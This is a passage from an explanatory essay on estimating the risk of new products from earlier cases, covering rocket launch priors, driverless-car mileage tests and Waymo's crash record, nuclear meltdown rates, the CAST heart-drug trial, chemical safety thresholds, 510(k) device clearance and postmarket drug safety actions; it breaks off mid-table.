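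The last column accounts for earlier flights of some parts on other rockets. The solid motors, upper-stage engines and some of the steering have flown before, so Cross and Vesely treat them as if they had already made five successful flights on this rocket. The first-stage engine, nose cone and software are new, so they get no adjustment. Counting the earlier flights lowers the risk from 13.4% to 9.0%, but the size of the drop depends on how quickly successful flights should reduce the estimate.

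### How much ten successes should count

Cross and Vesely also give a table of how the risk falls as a new rocket flies without failing. It starts at 13.4%, drops to 7.0% after one success and 2.4% after five, and reaches 1.3% after ten. A Beta prior with a mean of 13.4% and a weight of only 1.1 flights reproduces the whole table. After *n* successes, such a prior gives

$$\frac{0.134 \times 1.1}{1.1 + n}$$

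which is 0.147/11.1, or 1.3%, when *n* is 10. Yet the historical rates behind the 13.4% come from 151 launches. If the prior had the weight of all 151, ten successes would lower the estimate only to 12.6%.

As the first section showed, the right weight depends on how much true failure rates differ between members of the class, not on how many flights went into the average. The last column of the table below gives the spread in true failure rates that each weight implies.

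| Weight of the prior | After one success | After ten successes | After a failure on the first flight | Implied standard deviation of true failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 flights | 7.0% | 1.3% | 55% | 24 points |
| 4 flights | 10.7% | 3.8% | 31% | 15 points |
| 20 flights | 12.8% | 8.9% | 18% | 7 points |
| 151 flights | 13.3% | 12.6% | 14% | 3 points |

A weight of 151 is right only if all new rockets are almost equally reliable. A rocket that failed on its first flight would then be hardly more likely to fail on its second than one that had succeeded. A weight of 1.1 is close to the opposite extreme, and implies that about half of new rockets fail less than 1% of the time, while one in ten fails more than half the time.

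FAA's figures suggest that true failure rates vary widely among new operators. The differences between FAA's three groups are enough, by themselves, to limit a prior for all new operators to the weight of about four flights of data. However, FAA formed those groups after seeing the data, which may exaggerate the differences. Experienced developers probably differ less from one another than new operators do.

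A few successful flights are good evidence that a rocket has no serious design flaw, because such flaws usually become apparent on the first flight or two. They are much weaker evidence that it is free of occasional manufacturing errors, which might affect one rocket in fifty. Rockets also change as engineers correct faults, whereas the Beta calculation assumes a fixed failure rate. Cross and Vesely found that failures became rarer over the first ten flights. This could be because serious design flaws appear early, because engineers corrected faults, or because unreliable models were retired, leaving better ones to make the later flights. For a rocket from an experienced developer, 1.3% after ten successes therefore looks like the optimistic end of a range that extends to at least 4%.

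The credit for proven parts has the same weakness. Five imagined flights lower the estimated risk for one upper-stage engine from 2.0% to 0.2%. If the prior had the weight of the 148 engines actually flown, those five flights would lower the estimate only to 1.96%. An evaluator who doubts the fast rate of learning should therefore doubt most of the drop from 13.4% to 9.0%.

The FAA proposes a check for rockets already in service. After a failure, the operator counts the flights since the previous failure and should reconsider its prediction method if that number is below 1/(1.5*P*), where *P* is the predicted chance of failure. For a prediction of 5%, the threshold is 13.3 flights. But even if the true rate were exactly 5%, 49% of failures after the first would come within 13 flights of the previous one and trigger a review. That may be acceptable because the FAA intends the check only as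 a prompt to look again, but a result below the threshold is weak evidence that the prediction was wrong.

### Records without a failure

Some machines have long records with no serious failure at all, and dividing zero failures by the number of trials gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit instead. If a machine fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, it survives them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

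$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials would be less than 1 in 20.

The *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, gives a single estimate. It starts from the flat prior Beta(1, 1). After *n* successes the posterior is Beta(1, *n* + 1) for the failure rate, so the chance of failure on the next trial is

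$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

For a rocket with ten successes and no failures, Laplace's rule gives a failure rate of 8.3%, compared with 1.3% in NASA's table. The rule of three's upper limit, calculated exactly because *n* is so small, is 26%. Laplace's rule gives a 52% chance that the next ten flights will all succeed, compared with 91% under NASA's prior.

A flat prior isn't neutral, because the estimate it produces depends on how the evaluator divides up the flight. Before a rocket's first flight, Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure at 50%. If the evaluator divides the same flight into five phases and applies the rule to each, the chance that at least one phase fails is 97%. Anyone who has records of similar machines should therefore use them instead of a flat prior.

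The best-known use of the rule of three is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

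Even a safe car could fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer would have a 74% chance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

### Starting from a partial prior

The rule of three leaves out everything known about the car before it was driven on the road. A full Bayesian analysis would use that knowledge, but few engineers could justify a full probability distribution for a death rate this small. The software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation. The evaluator states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion.

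Suppose the designers aimed for a death rate ε, a tenth of the human rate *p*, and the evaluator is willing to say only that they succeeded with probability φ. The worst case puts all of that probability at ε itself, since any lower rate would have made a clean record more likely. It puts the rest just above *p*, because a car only slightly worse than human drivers is the unacceptable car most likely to get through the test. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car is no worse than human drivers is then at least

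$$\frac{\varphi e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\varphi e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\varphi)e^{-pn}}$$

| Initial confidence that the designers met their goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong engineering evidence can therefore replace most of the driving, while weak evidence means more driving is needed than the rule of three requires. A good basis for the initial confidence would be how often earlier projects with similar evidence met their goals, which again requires a reference class.

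Assuming the worst case can also give absurd results. After a single death, the least favourable prior would be one that had placed the evaluator's 90% on a death rate of exactly zero. The death rules out that rate, so the evaluator's confidence in the car would fall to zero, however many miles it had driven. For driverless cars, Zhao, Strigini and colleagues therefore also ask for a lower limit on the rate, set at the best that anyone could plausibly achieve.

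### When the software changes

A driverless car's software changes often, so an evaluator may want to carry an old version's record over to a new one. Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and Kizito Salako showed in 2020 that this can make the evaluator overconfident, even if the new version is certainly no worse and is in fact better.

Suppose the acceptable limit is 0.1 crashes per million miles. The evaluator thinks the old software was equally likely to be good, with 0.01 crashes per million miles, or bad, with 1 crash per million miles. The new version drives five million miles without a crash. If the evaluator uses their beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one, they get a 99% probability that the new version is good, because bad software would almost certainly have crashed by then.

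But perhaps the update cut the crash rate of bad software from 1 per million miles to 0.2 and left good software unchanged. The new version would then never be worse than the old one, but its crash rate could still be over the limit. The update would also have made the faults in bad software harder to detect, because software with a rate of 0.2 has a 37% chance of driving five million miles without a crash. The probability that the new version is good is therefore only 72%.

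### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
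|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

In the last row, Waymo had 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's expected count is 0.6 to 8.8, so luck can't explain the gap.

The comparison depends on police records, which miss many human crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the serious-injury figure. The human rates also include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo's figures therefore show an improvement on ordinary traffic, but they do not show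 how the cars compare with a careful driver.

Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin through June 2026. Both results can be right because they cover different years and different kinds of crash.

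This is strong evidence about the driving Waymo has already done, but it doesn't settle Kalra and Paddock's question for the software now on the road. Their target was a record without deaths, whereas Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. Their death rate for human drivers covered the whole country, including rural roads and freeways. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cars keep to urban roads that it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Many versions of the software also contributed to the 271 million miles.

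If the current version had driven 10 million miles without a serious crash, that record alone would prove little, because human drivers would have about a 12% chance of matching it. Meeting the 5% standard would take about 14 million such miles. As with Hy's Law, evaluators can learn much sooner by watching a more common event, such as less serious crashes. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at their past rate, about 7. This method works only if less serious crashes still predict serious ones after the software changes.

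Waymo approves each software release through tests and a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and later uses the crash record to check that this process works. The relevant past cases for a new release are earlier releases that passed the same process. If they all turned out to be safe, that is a good reason to trust the next one, though a weaker reason after a major redesign. To judge how strong the reason is, an outsider would need to know how much crash rates varied between releases, but Waymo breaks its figures down by city and type of crash instead.

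### Reactor meltdowns before and after Fukushima

Engineers can compare their calculated accident rates for nuclear reactors with decades of operating experience. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted ten accidents worldwide in which a reactor core at least partly melted, treating the three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 as one accident. These occurred over about 14,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), which is one accident per 1,450 reactor-years. In a 2008 industry study based on probabilistic risk assessments, the estimated rate for US reactors was one per 50,000 reactor-years.

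*Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) describes a similar gap for major accidents. With 400 reactors in operation, the historical rate implies one major accident every 25 years, while the engineers' calculations imply one every 2,500 years.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different reactors. Five of the ten accidents happened before 1970, some in experimental designs, while the industry's figure is for American plants after decades of improvements. If the true rate for the whole world had been one in 50,000, the chance of at least one accident between 1990 and 2011 would have been about 17%, so Fukushima alone doesn't refute the calculation. But starting the count in 1990 leaves out Chernobyl in 1986 and an accident in East Germany in 1989. With those included, the chance of so many accidents falls below 1%. Both reactors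 were Soviet designs, so it's debatable whether they belong in the class.

Some critics of nuclear power, by contrast, overestimated the risk. After Fukushima, an article in a French newspaper divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years and multiplied the result by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years. It got 1.22 and concluded that an accident in Europe was a certainty. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque object that a probability can't exceed 1. The figure is an expected number of accidents, which implies a 71% chance of at least one. Even that assumes that European reactors are as dangerous as the world's reactors have been on average since the 1950s.

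Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then asked how far Fukushima should change the estimate, and got very different answers from four models.

| Model | Accident rate per reactor-year before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,620 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% |
| Constant rate, with a prior from engineers' calculations | 1 in 2,460 | 1 in 2,280 | 8% |
| Rate that falls steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times |
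| Recent years count most | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 44 times |

They prefer the last model because their tests suggest that accidents in nearby years are related, which is expected when most of the same reactors are still running. Their summary describes the increase as tenfold, but the model's figures give a 44-fold increase. In a later version of the paper, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) found evidence of this link only when they counted less serious accidents as well as major disasters.

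A simple calculation explains most of the disagreement. If the earlier estimate was worth *a* accidents, one more accident multiplies it by about

$$\frac{a+1}{a}$$

The constant-rate model counts all nine earlier accidents in full, so a tenth accident raises the estimate by about 11%, or 8% after allowing for the extra year of operation. In the preferred model, each year counts 81% as much as the year after it. By 2010 the nine earlier accidents together counted for about 0.025 of an accident, so Fukushima was bound to multiply the estimate by about 40.

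Neither extreme is convincing. The constant-rate model gives an experimental reactor of 1959 the same weight as a modern power station, while the preferred model gives Chernobyl almost no weight. The preferred model's new rate would also mean 0.85 core-melt accidents a year among the world's 433 reactors, but none occurred in the next decade. It is more reasonable to ignore the accidents before 1970 and give some weight to the four between 1979 and 1989. Fukushima then raises the estimate by about 25% if those four count in full, and triples it if they together count as half an accident.

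The cause of an accident should also affect the estimate. The Fukushima plant was flooded by a tsunami more than ten metres high. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note that evidence of earlier waves that size on the same coast emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, and that both the operator and the regulator ignored it. They think other plants probably also stand in dangerous places under weak regulators. Fukushima should therefore raise the estimate sharply for a reactor on an exposed coast whose owner has not reviewed the flood risk, but only slightly for a well-regulated reactor far inland.

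## Judging a product by its resemblance to an earlier one

The FAA asks the operator of a new rocket to account for every earlier flight in similar circumstances, but the maker of a new medical device in the United States often has to compare it with only one earlier device. Such a comparison is an *analogy*, in which the evaluator infers from the known similarities between two things that they are alike in a further way.

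A reference class of ten earlier drugs shows their average effect and how much the effect varies from drug to drug. With only one earlier drug, the evaluator has to judge that variation from knowledge of how such drugs work. One precedent is enough only if similar products nearly always perform alike.

### What makes an analogy good

The philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed counting shared features. He reasoned that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why this fails. Nobody can say what counts as one property, and the choice of properties is rarely impartial, because an advocate lists similarities and a critic lists differences. Many similarities are also irrelevant. For example, a new pill is no safer for having the same colour,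 size and price as a safe one.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out three requirements for predicting a feature of a new case from an earlier one. The two cases must share observable properties. In the earlier case, those properties must be causally related to the predicted feature. The third requirement is that no one has shown that the new case lacks an essential property or cause of the earlier one.

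These requirements rule out some good analogies. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to points. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore proposes looser requirements. There must be a clear connection, causal or statistical, between the shared features and the predicted one in the earlier case, and there must be no known critical difference that would stop the connection from holding in the new case. Which differences are critical depends on the prediction. For example, a larger ball in a hip implant may affect how the joint wears but not how well bone grows onto the implant.

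Bartha claims only that an analogy that passes these tests is a reason to investigate. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, one of a group of compounds he was testing against spasms, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine had been known to do that, so he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. The resemblance was a good reason to test for pain relief, but it took those tests, on animals and eventually on people, to confirm his guess.

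### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Some heart attack survivors develop extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect a treated patient to do as well as one who had few extra beats to begin with.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. Patients were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

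| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |

The drugs increased deaths from the problem doctors expected them to prevent. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would not have detected the harm.

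The analogy relied on resemblance in a feature that does not control the outcome. Extra heartbeats were associated with a higher risk of death, but a badly damaged heart could have caused both, in which case removing the extra beats would not remove the risk. The two kinds of patient also differed in an obvious way, since only one kind had a powerful drug acting on the heart.

Hy's Law, the warning pattern for liver injury, is also an indirect sign of harm, but it has stronger evidence behind it. Earlier drugs that produced the pattern went on to cause liver failure, at a rate that FDA could estimate. Doctors had no such record to show that suppressing the extra heartbeats saves lives. They would have needed earlier treatments that had both suppressed the heartbeats and saved lives.

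The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators tried to enrol patients at greater risk and allowed a higher dose. They stopped the trial early again, because too many patients on moricizine died in the first two weeks and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit. By then an evaluator had two precedents, and both drugs shared with moricizine the feature suspected of causing harm. Their failures were a good reason not to prescribe moricizine based only on its effect on heartbeats, though they couldn't prove that it would do harm.

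### Safe intakes for untested chemicals

People take in traces of thousands of chemicals from food, packaging and other sources, too many for toxicologists to test thoroughly. Toxicologists therefore use a *threshold of toxicological concern*, an intake below which an untested chemical is unlikely to cause harm. They derive it from a whole class of chemicals instead of a single precedent.

In *Correlation of Structural Class with No-Observed-Effect Levels* (1996), Munro, Ford and colleagues collected animal studies of 613 chemicals. For each chemical, they recorded the *no-observed-effect level* (the highest dose at which researchers saw no effect), using the lowest figure when studies disagreed. They then sorted the chemicals into three classes using 33 questions, mostly about chemical structure, that Ford and two other toxicologists had published in 1978.

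| Class | Chemicals | Median no-effect level (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Fifth percentile (same unit) | Threshold for a person (mg per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: simple structure, easily broken down by the body | 137 | 116 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| II: less well understood, no clear sign of toxicity | 28 | 26 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| III: possibly toxic, or no strong reason to presume safety | 448 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

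The last column is the fifth percentile multiplied by a body weight of 60 kg and divided by a safety factor of 100. By convention, that factor allows for people being more sensitive than laboratory animals and for some people being more sensitive than others. For class III, this gives 0.15 × 60/100 = 0.09 mg a day.

Chemicals within a class vary widely in toxicity. If their no-effect levels follow the curve Munro and colleagues fitted, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the class III figures imply that two chemicals picked at random typically differ by a factor of about 11. About one time in ten, the second chemical's no-effect level is less than a hundredth of the first's. An evaluator who judged an untested chemical by one tested member of its class could therefore dangerously underestimate its toxicity. The threshold avoids this error by starting from a no-effect level near the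 toxic end of the class's range.

Munro and colleagues say a new chemical's no-effect level has a less than 5% chance of falling below the fifth percentile. This holds only if the new chemical is exchangeable with the tested ones. They point out that scientists often chose chemicals for testing because their structure looked suspicious, so an untested chemical is probably less toxic than the database suggests. This bias errs on the side of caution, unlike missing trials, which make new drugs look better than they are. Munro and colleagues also kept doubtful results that lowered the figures, such as a study linking isopropyl alcohol to birth defects at a tiny dose, which nothing else known about the chemical supported.

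The fitted curve is less cautious at the toxic end of class III. Eight of the 448 chemicals (1.8%) fell below its first percentile, where four or five would be expected. Reading the fifth percentile directly from the data gives 0.12 instead of 0.15, which would lower the threshold from 0.09 to about 0.07 mg a day. That change is small compared with the safety factor of 100. Even the 24 chemicals below the fifth percentile had no-effect levels 3 to 90 times the intake the threshold allows, though the safety margin is thin for the most toxic of them.

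The European Food Safety Authority still used the same three thresholds, expressed per kilogram of body weight, in its *Guidance on the use of the threshold of toxicological concern approach* (2019). If people take in more of a chemical than its threshold, the evaluator has to assess the chemical's safety in another way.

When a chemical is known to differ from the rest of its class in a way that affects the harm it could do, toxicologists give it a much lower limit or exclude it from the method. Munro and colleagues did not cover cancer or genetic mutations in their database, and they did not intend their thresholds for chemicals suspected of causing cancer by damaging genes. Regulators generally assume that such chemicals have no completely safe dose, because a single mutation might start a tumour. The European guidance sets the threshold for these chemicals at 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram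 a day, which is 600 times lower than for class III. Toxicologists exclude a few families of carcinogens, including the aflatoxins (poisons from mould) and the N-nitroso compounds, because they are so potent that even this limit might not protect people. Organophosphates and carbamates, groups that include many insecticides, have their own threshold at a fifth of the class III level.

### From one chemical to a close relative

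When an untested chemical has a well-studied close relative, toxicologists may use *read-across*, taking the relative's test result as the prediction. This analogy can be more precise than a class threshold if the two chemicals behave alike. The evaluator has to show that they are much closer in toxicity than two random members of class III, which typically differ elevenfold. The evaluator can check this by hiding the results of tested chemicals, predicting each from its nearest relative, and measuring the errors.

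A similar structure is not enough by itself. Munro and colleagues explain that toxicity also depends on how a chemical reaches the tissue it affects, which enzymes convert it into something else and how quickly the body removes it. Two similar molecules can break down into different products, so a good argument for read-across concerns what happens in the body. An international committee on food additives reasoned this way when it decided that octanoic acid, a fatty acid, needed no numerical limit even though nobody had done the classical toxicity studies. The acid occurs naturally in food and in the body, and scientists know how the body processes it.

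European chemicals law accepts read-across in place of some new animal tests, but a company has to justify it for the particular chemical and effect. This fits Bartha's view that how much a difference matters depends on what is being predicted. For example, data on a similar chemical may predict skin irritation well but birth defects poorly.

### Clearing a device as "substantially equivalent"

US law has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976, from low-risk products such as toothbrushes (class I) to high-risk ones, including many implants (class III). Class III devices are supposed to go through *premarket approval*, the only route that requires clinical data. Most other devices that need FDA's permission use the *510(k)* route, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. The predicate may have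 entered the market the same way, in a chain of comparisons going back to devices sold before 1976.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) describes two weaknesses in this arrangement. A finding of equivalence means only that FDA considers the new device at least as safe and effective as its predicate, which may never have been tested. A device recalled by its maker could also serve as a predicate, unless FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it. The 1976 law also let some class III devices use the 510(k) route temporarily, and 19 types could still do so at the end of 2012, including hip implants in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup.

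One of these was DePuy's ASR XL. Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* reproduces the company's application, which named seven predicates and contained no clinical data. DePuy wrote, "A modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes." The FDA cleared the device in July 2008.

Two months later, Australia's registry of joint replacements reported that the implant needed *revision*, or surgery to replace it, unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of the implants had been revised within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 Americans had received metal-on-metal hips, and that nearly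 half of one type failed within six years.

FDA's 2008 decision covered only the larger sizes. The agency had cleared the original ASR system in August 2005, so by 2008 it could have asked how those implants were performing in patients, which would have been far better evidence than a comparison of designs. The seven predicates were also not seven independent precedents. Some were stems or adapters instead of cups, and another, the ASR 300 cup, had used the original ASR as a predicate, according to Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*.

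### How the chain of comparisons failed

Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, quotes their finding that the chain ended in three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash. The researchers say these hips had gone out of use because they needed revision much more often than others, which would mean that even a perfect copy would have been a bad implant. The McKee-Farrar's record is open to dispute, however, since some long-term results were similar to those of the standard hip of its time.

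The ASR XL was also the first device to combine its particular surface with a metal-on-metal joint and a large ball, though each feature had a precedent. A feature can be safe in one design and harmful in another, so precedents for the separate features don't show that the combination is safe.

Small differences can also add up along a chain of similar products. Suppose surgeons revise 3% of the original implants within five years, and each of 15 successive designs has a revision rate 1.1 times its predecessor's. The fifteenth design then has a rate of 12.5%, even though each device closely resembled the one before.

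| Comparison | Revision rates | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| First new design against the original | 3.3% and 3% | About 53,000 |
| Fifteenth design against the original | 12.5% and 3% | About 120 |

The last column gives the trial size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No maker could afford to test every step, but a modest trial would detect the total difference. This example is invented, and Ardaugh and colleagues' family tree doesn't show how much each change to the ASR's ancestors affected the revision rate. But the example suggests comparing every new device with a fixed standard, such as the best established implant, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

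Analogies can also fail when the new product is used under different conditions. Surgeons have long used synthetic mesh to repair hernias. Makers later cited such meshes as predicates for mesh inserted through the vagina to support sagging pelvic organs. The tissue there and the strains on it differ from those in a hernia repair. In 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining makers to stop selling mesh for this use because they hadn't shown that it was safe and effective enough.

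The original meshes were not well documented either. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the public FDA records for 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were older than the 1976 law, six had no summary on file, and the summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without details. None had clinical data on file. The thresholds for chemicals are also limited by the data behind them. Munro and colleagues used only studies in which animals swallowed the chemical, so their figures can't be applied directly to chemicals that people inhale.

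### Devices with recalled predecessors

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined whether recalled devices had predicates that had also been recalled. They studied 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. (Class I is FDA's most serious kind of recall and is unrelated to the class I device category.) They could identify the predicates of 127 devices, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate with a class I recall of its own.

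Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices. Devices whose predicates had a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as those in a matched group to have one themselves (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

The ratio doesn't prove that a recalled predicate causes the later recall. Some kinds of device are inherently riskier than others, a device and its predicate are usually of the same kind, and matching may not have removed this difference entirely. But whatever the reason, a recalled predicate is a warning about the new device. The finding supports the idea behind the 510(k) route, that similar devices tend to perform similarly, but the rules let makers claim the resemblance while ignoring how the earlier device had turned out.

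The absolute risk is still fairly low. According to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, 510(k) devices had a 0.9% chance of a class I recall within nine years. If the matched group's risk was about the same, a device with a recalled predicate would have a risk of about 6%. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that 197 of 3,194 devices (6.2%) had been recalled, but only 11 had class I recalls.

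MedTech Dive describes another study, in which new devices were 81% more likely than average to be recalled if their predicates had three or more ongoing recalls. Devices with older predicates had fewer recalls. This may be because a product with a serious fault is less likely to stay in use for long, so an older predicate is less likely to have such a fault.

More distant ancestors are less informative. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* analysed 2,118 hip devices and found that 32 of 51 recent ones were linked, directly or indirectly, to a predicate recalled for a design fault. But some devices in the network had as many as 242 descendants. When so many devices are related, a link to a recalled ancestor is hard to avoid, so it is weak evidence about the new device.

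### What the equivalence route saves

The main defence of the 510(k) route is that the alternative would be slow and expensive. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, FDA reviewers handled 13,199 class I and II submissions through this route between 2003 and 2007, compared with 217 original applications for premarket approval. Sending every device through premarket approval would have multiplied the number of applications by about 60. Patients would have waited longer for small improvements. For example, a trial of five-year revision rates for a new size of hip implant would take more than five years. Makers might have abandoned many such improvements.

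The 510(k) route also has a better recall record than critics sometimes suggest. In the same review, devices cleared this way accounted for 80 of 113 serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71%), though they made up about 98% of the submissions and original applications just described. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* similarly found that 12.6% of 510(k) devices had a recall of some kind within nine years, against 32.0% of devices with premarket approval. Stricter review therefore doesn't guarantee a safe device, though the comparison can't show that lighter review makes devices safer, because the riskiest devices go through premarket approval. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* covers an analysis of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval, in which most of what was known before approval didn't predict later recalls.

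The defence is much weaker for high-risk devices. Class III products made up about 2% of the devices FDA cleared through the 510(k) route from 2003 to 2007, but accounted for 13 of the 80 serious recalls (16%). The recalls don't cover exactly the same period, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Rita Redberg, senior author on the ASR study, argues in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that all high-risk devices should go through randomised trials. FDA has required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements since 2016.

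Requiring a trial of every new implant might still be too demanding, and a registry can reveal some failures sooner. Ardaugh and colleagues note that the ASR's high revision rate was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. Equivalence is therefore easier to accept when someone is tracking the results and users can stop using a faulty product, as they can with a toothbrush but not with a hip implant, which takes another operation to replace.

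## When the harms of new medicines appear

Australia's registry showed the high failure rate of DePuy's ASR hip within nine months, but the less common harms of a new medicine usually take years to discover. An evaluator can use earlier medicines to make initial estimates of how likely a new one is to have an undiscovered harm and how long that harm would take to discover. Three years without trouble is reassuring if most harms are discovered within one year, but not if most take ten.

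### Safety actions after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms or their products) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted three kinds of safety action: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label), and public FDA communications about new risks.

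By February 2017, 71 of the 222 medicines (32%) had had at least one such action. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years, and the middle half of these times ranged from 2.5 to 6.0 years. Only 3 of the 123 actions were withdrawals, so the base rate of withdrawal was about 1% of the 222 medicines.

Trials before approval are too small and too short to find many of these problems. According to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*, earlier work by the same Yale group found that most pivotal trials, the main ones supporting approval, had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less.

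### What a clean period is worth

Let *p* be the share of medicines that will ever have a safety action, and *F* the share of those first actions that regulators have usually taken by a given time. A fraction *pF* of all medicines have then already had their first action. The remaining 1 − *pF* still have clean records, and *p*(1 − *F*) of them have an action to come. For a medicine with a clean record, the chance of a later action is therefore

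$$\frac{p(1-F)}{1-pF}$$

This applies Bayes' rule as in the liver-injury example, with 1 − *F* as the chance that a harmful medicine has shown no sign of harm so far. With *p* = 0.32 and *F* = 0.5, more than four years without a sign of harm lower the probability that the medicine is harmful only from 32% to 19% (0.16/0.84).

| Years since approval without an action | Share of the study's first actions taken by then | Chance of a later action | Chance if another 8% of medicines have a first action after the study ended |
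|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 32% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 25% | 26% | 35% |
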